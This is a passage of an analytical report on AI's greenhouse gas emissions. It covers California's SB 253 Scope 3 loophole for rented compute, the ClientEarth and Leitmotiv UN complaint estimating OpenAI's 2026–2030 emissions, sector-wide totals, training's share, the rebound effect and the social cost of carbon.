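In the hypothetical training run at the start of this report, a developer that owned its data center would have to report the 272 tonnes of emissions from grid electricity. If it rented the same machines and classed all of the run's emissions as Scope 3, it would not have to report any of them.

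The data center's owner should still report those 272 tonnes, and Microsoft and Amazon are well above the law's threshold. But the owner reports one total for all its customers, so Californians would learn that Microsoft's emissions had gone up but not how much of the increase came from OpenAI. The owner and the tenant could also each assign the electricity to the other, and then neither mandatory total would include it.

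The majority described Scope 3 as "diffuse third-party conduct in the value chain". That description fits the mines and factories behind a server, but it fits a rented training cluster poorly. The developer decides what runs on the cluster and for how long, and the one company that rents it out can measure its electricity use. A rule requiring companies to report the electricity used by the servers they rent would concern their own operations much more directly, so it would probably have a better chance in court than a rule covering all of Scope 3. Morrison Foerster expects that California's legislature may propose new climate reporting laws in 2027.

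Companies that build their own power supply have less room to choose. Joshi (2026) reports in *State of AI Climate Impact 2026* that Anthropic agreed in November to buy 1.7 gigawatts of fossil-fuelled generators for $3.4 billion. Joshi, a strong critic of the industry, estimates that they would emit about 6 million tonnes a year. That is plausible but assumes heavy use. The generators would have to run at full power all year at 0.40 kg per kilowatt-hour, or about 63% of the time at the 0.64 kg that CLEER assumes for on-site gas. If Anthropic ran them itself, their exhaust would count as Scope 1 emissions, and the ruling left Scope 1 reporting in place. By Joshi's estimate, a year of these emissions would be over 500 times what Meta reported for training Llama 3.1.

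Anthropic rents computing capacity from SpaceX in Memphis. Joshi cites an analyst who estimates from Anthropic's payments that the site handles half of Anthropic's queries. Payments are a rough guide to queries, and Anthropic could use some of the capacity for training. Whether it uses the capacity for queries or training, Anthropic could class the turbines' exhaust as Scope 3 because it only rents the capacity.

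### The first filings

Both companies said before the deadline that they were preparing for it. Anthropic told Raimonde and Maxwell that it was working with Watershed, a carbon accounting firm, to measure its company-wide footprint, and OpenAI said it was coordinating with its data center partners. Both had also been hiring people to do the reporting.

What they filed is not publicly known. Joshi wrote on November 11, the day after the deadline, that Anthropic had never disclosed any energy or emissions data. On November 16, Marketplace reported that neither company had yet issued a carbon report. Neither appears to have published its figures since.

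When figures appear, a low number will need checking before anyone judges the company by it. It could reflect efficient computing, or only the company's decision to class its rented data centers as Scope 3. Clean-energy certificates can also reduce a Scope 2 total, under rules that the Greenhouse Gas Protocol is now revising, as Heatmap reports. The most useful addition would be the amount of electricity used in rented data centers, with the landlord's name, which companies can disclose voluntarily under SB 253.

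### What the EU's rules would add

The Corporate Sustainability Reporting Directive is the EU's main law on corporate environmental reporting. Its climate standard requires companies to report their Scope 1, 2 and 3 emissions, their energy use and a plan for bringing the business into line with the Paris climate agreement. Raimonde and Maxwell expect the directive to apply to OpenAI and Anthropic by 2029.

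Including Scope 3 would largely remove the advantage of renting. A developer could still choose which scope to report its rented computing under, but it would have to report the emissions either way. California's reports would also include the emissions from making the chips, which they now leave out.

The date is far from certain, though. The EU has already narrowed and delayed the directive under pressure from the Trump administration, and it could do so again. Several other countries have adopted investor-focused reporting standards from the International Sustainability Standards Board, but some have kept them voluntary.

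The directive doesn't ask for figures by model. Luccioni and colleagues want governments to require AI companies to break down their environmental reports by model, type of use and physical site, which they argue would fit existing provisions of the EU's AI Act. Companies that signed the Act's code of practice for developers of general-purpose models scored slightly higher in the 2025 index than those that hadn't. Wan and colleagues attribute most of that difference to subjects such as usage policies. Only three companies published any environmental figures, so the code can't have added much to what the public knew about energy by then.

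### Whether developers should report each model

The best argument for separate figures is that customers need them. A company that buys AI services must count their emissions in its own Scope 3 to get a complete footprint, but for now it can only guess at them. Sasha Luccioni told Raimonde and Maxwell that many businesses want to choose AI with the climate in mind but are "flying blind". A total for all of OpenAI would not help them choose between two of its models.

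Customers may also be able to get the data sooner than governments. Luccioni and colleagues suggest that companies write disclosure requirements into their contracts with AI suppliers, and that public bodies do the same when they buy AI. A large bank or a health ministry has substantial bargaining power, and a contract doesn't raise the free speech problem that stopped California's Scope 3 rule.

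It is less clear whether publishing the figures would reduce emissions. Mary Nichols, a former head of California's air regulator, hopes publication will press companies to cut emissions. The cuts of 7% to 8% cited in the ruling came from studies of mandatory Scope 1 and 2 reporting by whole companies, and there is no comparable evidence yet for AI models. A label on a model could have a smaller effect, since customers mostly choose by quality and price, or a larger one if big buyers required it.

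Opponents of California's laws said that reporting would impose massive costs. That concern is serious for a firm with thousands of suppliers, but much weaker for a training run, because the developer already logs and pays for its GPU-hours. A developer that rents would have to ask the data center operator for the building's energy overhead and power source, which are a few numbers per site.

The better objection is that comparisons between models can mislead. The measurements that Luccioni and colleagues list range from 0.06 to 3,426 watt-hours per 1,000 queries, a 57,000-fold difference. The lowest figure is for a tiny model that picks out answers from a given passage, and the highest is for a large model that writes text. Among models that write text, the lowest figure is 18.9 watt-hours, which reduces the difference to about 180-fold, and some of that reflects the quality of the answers.

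Their table of training footprints appears to contain an error. It lists 356 MWh and 14 tonnes of emissions for the smallest of Meta's first Llama models. At the average carbon intensity of American electricity, which Meta used in its paper on those models, 14 tonnes implies about 36 MWh. The energy figure looks ten times too high, probably because of a misplaced decimal point. If specialists can make that mistake, someone independent should check published figures, rather than leaving the job to customers with no training in carbon accounting.

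Developers could also choose what to include in their footprint to make it look smaller. Olmo 3's footprint is 647 tonnes for the final runs alone and 4,251 for everything. A ranking that ignored this difference could put a developer that counts everything below one that pollutes more but counts less. Maura Hodge of the accounting firm KPMG told Raimonde and Maxwell that there is no standardised way yet to measure the emissions of training or of AI hardware.

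Several bodies are working on standards, including the Green Software Foundation, the International Organization for Standardization and the OECD, according to Luccioni and colleagues. They warn that separate efforts could leave different countries with different rules, and they expect formal standards to take years. In the meantime, they recommend tools such as the AI Energy Score, which two of them helped to create. It compares the energy that models use on the same task, so a model that writes text isn't compared with one that searches for passages. The score covers only the use of a finished model, so it doesn't resolve how to count the energy used in training.

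A simple interim rule would have developers publish the inputs that Mozafari and colleagues ask for and list development separately, as Morrison and colleagues suggest. A company that considered its GPU-hours too sensitive could still publish its electricity use, rounded to one significant figure. Ten of the 13 companies in Stanford's index disclosed less than that.

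## The UN complaint against OpenAI and the sector's total emissions

In early December 2026, two European groups complained to the United Nations that OpenAI is harming human rights by adding to climate change. They estimate that the company could cause about 116 million tonnes (Mt) of CO2e between 2026 and 2030, or 23 Mt a year on average. For comparison, the International Energy Agency (IEA) put the emissions of all the world's data centers at 182 Mt in 2024. Training AI models probably caused less than a sixth of that, and any single training run only a tiny fraction, but total data center emissions are growing fast, mostly because of AI.

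### What the complaint asks for

The complaint comes from ClientEarth, a British organisation of environmental lawyers, and Leitmotiv, a Dutch think tank on the digital economy. They sent it to the Special Procedures of the UN Human Rights Council, independent experts who interpret human rights law. According to Leitmotiv's *Leading AI company OpenAI faces legal action over climate impact* (2026), the groups want the experts to clarify OpenAI's responsibilities on climate change and what information it has to share with the public. If the experts take up the case, they would send OpenAI an "allegation letter" asking for answers.

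*Why OpenAI's Climate Impact is a Human Rights Issue* (Nowak and van Veen, 2026) argues on behalf of the two groups that OpenAI's growing emissions contribute to climate change, which threatens the food, water and livelihoods that human rights law protects. Under the UN's Guiding Principles on Business and Human Rights, companies are responsible for respecting those rights, so the paper argues that OpenAI should cut its emissions and explain how it will do so.

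The link between climate change and human rights is well established, and the International Court of Justice recognised it in a 2025 opinion. It is harder to show that this link creates a duty for one company. Nowak and van Veen refer to "legal standards corporations are bound by", but the Guiding Principles are not a treaty, the court's opinion mainly concerned states, and the UN experts cannot order OpenAI to do anything. At 23 Mt a year, OpenAI would cause about 0.04% of the world's emissions, though almost any single polluter could use its small share as an excuse. ClientEarth hopes to get an expert opinion that it can use against AI companies in court.

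OpenAI has not published its own estimate. Spokesperson Aaron McLear told WIRED that the company is "working with partners who prioritize clean energy" and wants to help utilities add more of it, according to Bot Mutiny's *ClientEarth and Leitmotiv File UN Complaint Over OpenAI Emissions, WIRED Reports* (2026). McLear declined to share the Scope 1 and 2 reports that OpenAI has filed in California. Those reports may leave out most of the computing that OpenAI rents.

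### How the groups reached 116 million tonnes

Leitmotiv's exact figure is 115.78 Mt. It includes the electricity that data centers use, their construction, and the manufacture of components such as GPUs. The full method is in the complaint, but simple arithmetic gives an idea of how much electricity the estimate implies. If all the emissions came from electricity at 0.35 kg per kilowatt-hour, roughly the US average:

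*115.78 Mt ÷ 0.35 kg per kWh ÷ 5 years = about 66 TWh a year*

*66 TWh ÷ 8,760 hours = about 7.5 GW*

The estimate probably assumes a lower average power draw, because construction and hardware account for part of the total. The average would also be lower if the electricity were dirtier, at about 5.4 gigawatts using Epoch AI's value for gas of 0.49 kg per kilowatt-hour. Epoch AI also estimated that all the AI chips sold as of 2025 would draw about 30 gigawatts at full load, so 5 to 7 gigawatts is a lot for one company, but possible if OpenAI and its partners keep expanding until 2030. The estimate is largely a forecast of construction. If many of the sites open late or never, the total could fall by tens of millions of tonnes, so the decimal places in 115.78 mean very little.

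The estimate leaves out the private gas plants that a growing number of data centers are building, and Leitmotiv co-founder Max Schulze told WIRED that it could therefore be conservative. WIRED's *Gas-Fired Data Centers Could Emit More Greenhouse Gases Than Entire Nations* uses air permits to calculate that gas projects at 11 campuses linked to companies including OpenAI, Meta, Microsoft and xAI could emit more than 129 million tons a year. That is more than Leitmotiv's figure for OpenAI over five years. But permit figures tend to overstate real emissions, and only some of the campuses serve OpenAI.

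Much of the 116 Mt would also appear in the reports of companies that rent data centres to OpenAI, such as Microsoft, so adding the companies' totals would count those emissions twice. Leitmotiv calls the emissions "additional", which is true only if no other company would have used the same chips and power.

### The 127 million tons in news reports

Bot Mutiny reports that WIRED gave the estimate as more than 127 million tons. This is almost certainly the same estimate in American short tons, rather than a second, higher one. A short ton is about 9% lighter than a tonne, so 115.78 million tonnes equals 127.6 million short tons.

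The comparison with Norway and Ireland is more confusing because it sets five years of emissions against one. The groups point out that OpenAI's emissions from 2026 to 2030 could exceed the two countries' combined annual emissions. In an average year, OpenAI would emit about a fifth as much as the two countries. *Lawyers challenge OpenAI with complaint to the UN Human Rights Council* (Woollacott, 2026) and *‘Remarkable responsibility’* (Euronews, 2026) repeat the comparison and state both periods correctly, but a hurried reader could still conclude that OpenAI pollutes more than Norway and Ireland.

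WIRED's other comparison, with 30 coal plants, has the same problem. Dividing 115.78 Mt by 30 gives 3.9 Mt, about what one American coal plant emits in a year. The estimate equals the emissions of six such plants over five years.

An annual average also doesn't show growth. If OpenAI's emissions rose by 50% a year and added up to the same total, they would be about 9 Mt in 2026 and 44 Mt in 2030. The 2030 figure is about what Norway emits now, and would have been a fairer comparison.

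### Totals for data centers and for AI

The IEA's 182 Mt figure covers all data centers worldwide, including those that run email, video and ordinary business software. EHN's *Lack of big tech transparency hides reality of data center environmental costs* cites research suggesting this is a significant underestimate, because few technology companies publish their data centers' electricity use. EM360Tech (2026) attributes 0.5% of global carbon emissions to data centers and cites a projection of 300 to 500 Mt a year by 2035.

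In November 2026, the IEA projected that data centers' electricity use would double by 2030, from about 485 TWh in 2025 to 1,000 TWh, with AI causing three quarters of the growth. Nowak and van Veen report that the agency expects emissions to rise 70%, which would bring the 2024 figure to roughly 310 Mt. The United Nations University expects slightly lower electricity use in 2030 (935 TWh) but higher carbon emissions (399 Mt), according to *UN calculates nation-sized environmental footprints for AI and data centers* (2026). The two forecasts differ mainly in their assumptions about how clean the electricity will be.

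There is some reason to doubt the cleaner forecast, at least for the United States. In his November 2026 briefing, Joshi reports that fossil fuels' share of the generating capacity waiting to connect to American grids rose from 26% to 51% in two years. But many projects in that queue never get built.

The most detailed recent count is a Harvard-led study of 403 large American data centers from May 2024 to April 2025. Guidi, Dominici and colleagues (2026), in *Assessing the Carbon Emissions and Energy Consumption of U.S. Hyperscale Data Centers*, the June version of the study, estimated each site's capacity and assumed that it used 58% of this on average:

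*403 sites × 39.9 MW × 8,760 hours × 58% = about 82 TWh*

They then assigned each site the average mix of power plants on its regional grid. The result was 45 Mt of CO2, with a range of 37 to 54 Mt.

*Study estimates magnitude of US data center pollution* (Borenstein and McDermott, 2026) reports that the journal version, published in November, has the same 82 TWh but only 25.7 Mt. The emissions per kilowatt-hour must have fallen from 545 grams to about 313. The new total implies that data centers use electricity about 15% cleaner than the US average of 370 grams, whereas the same group has also claimed that their electricity has 48% more carbon than that average.

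A third figure for this study, 31 Mt, comes from Atkin, who writes the climate newsletter HEATED. It may be the upper end of the published range, since the June version's highest estimate of electricity use, 99 TWh, would give 31 Mt at 313 grams per kilowatt-hour. Atkin calls the result a "massive undercount" because the researchers had to leave out 272 possible sites. The researchers estimate, by comparison with IEA data, that their sample covers 56% to 82% of the electricity used by American data centers of this type. The emissions figure includes everything those data centers do, not only AI. The group's earlier study, *Environmental Burden of United States Data Centers in the Artificial Intelligence Era* (Guidi, Dominici and colleagues, 2024), covered 2,132 American data centers of all kinds and put their emissions at over 105 million tons of CO2e.

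For AI alone, *Environmental impact and net-zero pathways for sustainable artificial intelligence servers* (Xiao, Fuso Nerini and colleagues, 2025) estimates that new AI servers in the United States could add 24 to 44 Mt to annual emissions between 2024 and 2030. A widely shared headline misread this as "24 million cars", an error corrected in The Next Web's *How many cars’ worth of CO2 will US data centres really emit?* At 4.6 tonnes per car per year, the equivalent is 5 to 10 million cars.

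| What the figure covers | AI only? | Period | Emissions |
|---|---|---|---|
| All data centers worldwide (IEA) | No | 2024 | 182 Mt |
| All data centers worldwide (UN University) | No | 2030 | 399 Mt |
| 403 large American data centers | No | May 2024 to April 2025 | 25.7 Mt |
| New AI servers in the United States | Yes | Per year, 2024–2030 | 24–44 Mt |
| OpenAI, with hardware and construction | Yes | Average year, 2026–2030 | 23 Mt |

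The last two rows are hard to reconcile. Leitmotiv expects OpenAI alone to emit about as much as the low estimate for all new AI servers in the country. Leitmotiv also counts construction and sites abroad, which explains some of the discrepancy. Beyond that, either its estimate is too high or the 2025 study underestimated the building boom.

Joshi makes the largest claim, that AI is "potentially" emitting more over its life cycle than all international aviation. International aviation emits roughly half a billion tonnes of CO2 a year, nearly three times the IEA's figure for all data centers. Emissions from making chips and buildings could close part of that gap, especially if they are all counted in the year of construction. Even so, the claim would be too strong without "potentially". Joshi also calculates that Anthropic's planned data centers could emit nearly 20 Mt a year, close to Leitmotiv's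 average for OpenAI.

### How much of the total could be training

None of these totals separates training from other uses, so training's emissions can only be roughly estimated. If AI used a fifth of data centers' electricity in 2024, it was responsible for about 36 Mt of emissions. Training and experiments made up 40% of AI's share at Google from 2019 to 2021, and Mistral's figures for Large 2 imply at least 77%. Applying these percentages to the 36 Mt gives 15 to 28 Mt for training and experiments, or 8% to 15% of the emissions from all data centers.

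Final training runs would account for a small part of this total. They took about 10% of OpenAI's spending on research computing and 18% of Olmo 3's GPU-hours. Applying those shares gives 1 to 5 Mt worldwide for final training runs. Even the low end is over 100 times what Meta reported for Llama 3.1, so the true figure may well be lower.

### Google's forecast that training emissions would shrink

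In a 2022 paper, Patterson and colleagues at Google forecast that training's carbon footprint would plateau and then shrink. They reasoned that efficient model designs, specialised chips, well-run cloud data centers and locations with clean electricity could together cut a training run's emissions up to 1,000-fold. Machine learning had also stayed below 15% of Google's energy use for three years. The forecast depended on the whole field adopting these practices.

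The evidence since then mostly goes against it. *The Environmental Impacts of Language Model Training Keep Rising* (2025) bases the conclusion in its title on estimates for many well-known models. The largest published emissions figures rose from 552 tonnes for GPT-3 in 2020 to about 15,000 for GPT-4 in 2023, and to between 73,000 and 154,000 for Grok 4 in 2025. Efficiency did improve, and Google calculated that its 2020 chips could train GPT-3 with less than half the emissions of the original run. But developers also trained far larger models.

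The largest training runs are a poor guide to the field's total emissions. Meta reported 82% lower emissions for Llama 4 than for Llama 3.1, and most of Anthropic's 2026 models took fewer than 10²⁶ operations to train. Growth in the final training runs may therefore have slowed, at least at some companies. Slower growth would not reduce total emissions if developers ran more experiments, as the Allen Institute did for Olmo 3.

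Google's researchers could reply that their forecast depended on the field following their advice, which it never did. xAI, for instance, probably trained Grok 4 largely on gas-fired power. That is a fair defence of their reasoning, but it makes the forecast much less useful, since companies had no obligation to follow the advice.

### The rebound effect

When a technology becomes more efficient, it usually becomes cheaper to use, so people use it more. Economists call this the rebound effect. Suppose new chips halve the electricity a chatbot uses for each answer. If people ask for the same number of answers, electricity use falls by 50%. If lower prices lead them to ask for 50% more, it falls by only 25%. If they ask for three times as many, it rises by 50%.

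The last case is known as the Jevons paradox, after the economist who argued in 1865 that better steam engines had increased Britain's use of coal. The United Nations University's report on AI warns of the same pattern, according to Green Queen's *‘Mismeasured’*.

Cases where efficiency and total use rose together are easy to find. Google reported that the energy used by its median Gemini prompt fell 33-fold within a year, yet the company's electricity use rose by 37% in 2025. This is consistent with a rebound but does not prove one, because models also got better, companies added AI to products whether or not users had asked for it, and investors paid for the expansion. Measuring the rebound requires estimating how much people would have used AI if its cost had not fallen. No such estimate seems to exist, so the rise in training emissions does not prove a rebound either.

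Coding agents offer better circumstantial evidence of a rebound. Hausfather's agent processed 3.2 billion tokens in eight weeks. At GPT-4's launch price of $30 per million input tokens, this would have cost about $96,000, which very few people would have paid. Falling prices made such use affordable, and prices fell partly because of efficiency gains. Some rebound is therefore almost certain, but whether it outweighs the savings is unknown.

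### The cost of the damage from one training run

Andy Masley, who also criticised the water estimates, argues that a training run's environmental impact occurs only once, is shared by a huge number of users, and is small compared with the run's benefits and with the impact of other industries. One way to check this is to use the social cost of carbon, which estimates in dollars the harm from one more tonne of CO2, including deaths from heat, lost crops and rising seas. The US Environmental Protection Agency's central estimate from 2023 is $190 a tonne, with a range of $120 to $340 depending on how heavily future harm is weighted.

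| Source of emissions | Emissions | Damage at $190 a tonne |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-3, final run | 552 t | $105,000 |
| Llama 3.1, final runs | 11,390 t | $2.2 million |
| Grok 4, final run (Epoch AI) | 154,000 t | $29 million |
| OpenAI, 2026–2030 (Leitmotiv) | 115.78 Mt | $22 billion |
| All data centers, 2024 (IEA) | 182 Mt | $35 billion |

At $2 per GPU-hour, the computing for Grok 4's final run would have cost about $490 million, so the climate damage adds 6%. If 10 million people use the model, the damage is about $3 each. On these numbers, Masley is right about a single run. If people value a model at more than its price plus 6%, it does more good than climate harm, even though most of that harm falls on other people.

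Critics reply that the growth of the whole sector is what matters. The $35 billion for data centers recurs every year and is rising. In the United States alone, data centers' electricity caused $24.6 billion of damage in 2025 from air pollution and greenhouse gases, according to *Measuring the impact of data centers in the United States economy*. The gas plants companies build for AI can also run for decades. Joshi projects that, without regulation, the growth in AI data centers would add more emissions in 2035 alone than electric vehicles will have saved worldwide in the previous ten years. The projection assumes the boom continues for another nine years, so it is better read as a warning than a forecast.

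The critics chose the more important number for climate policy, total emissions, because that is what determines warming. A large total is a reason to make companies pay for the damage, but it does not show that AI does more harm than good, just as it would not for aviation or steel. A charge of $190 a tonne would have cost xAI about $29 million for training Grok 4. That would hardly have stopped the training, but it would have given xAI a reason to look for cleaner electricity. The same charge on every data center would affect where companies build and which fuels they burn.

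### Whether AI will cut emissions elsewhere

Technology companies often answer that AI will save more carbon than it emits. The IEA estimated in 2025 that widespread use of existing AI applications, such as those that make factories, buildings and power grids more efficient, could avoid about 1,400 Mt of CO2 in 2035, about three to five times the 300 to 500 Mt projected for data centers that year. Former US vice president Al Gore, interviewed by Borenstein and McDermott, cited a study by the economist Nicholas Stern that predicts an even larger saving, 6% to 9% of greenhouse gas emissions by 2030.

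These are estimates of what AI could do. The IEA itself warned that such wide adoption is not guaranteed, and a rebound could cancel part of the savings. If AI makes trucking cheaper, for example, companies may ship more goods by road.

The savings may also come from a different kind of AI. *The AI Climate Hoax* (Joshi, 2026), a review published in February, sorted the industry's climate claims by type of AI and strength of evidence. Most of the claims concerned older forms of machine learning, not chatbots, and only a minority cited academic research. A small program that adjusts a building's heating, for example, can save energy without a large language model or a new gas-powered data center, so its savings do not offset that data center's emissions.

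AI can also increase emissions outside data centers. For example, an oil company can use it to find and extract oil more cheaply. *AI's climate problem is worse than we thought* (Atkin, 2026) describes a study that found AI's climate impact extends far beyond data centers. A fair account of that impact would have to include these increases as well as the emissions AI helps avoid.

The industry's claim may still prove right. The growth in AI would offset data centers' emissions in 2035 if it led to between a fifth and a third of the savings the IEA considers possible, and general-purpose models may speed up research on batteries or cheaper clean power. But the emissions are happening now, while most of the savings are forecasts. Simon Stiell, the UN's climate chief, said in November that "claims about future emissions savings cannot excuse rising pollution now". A company that wants credit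 for savings could measure a factory's fuel use with and without its AI system, then subtract the emissions from building and running the system.
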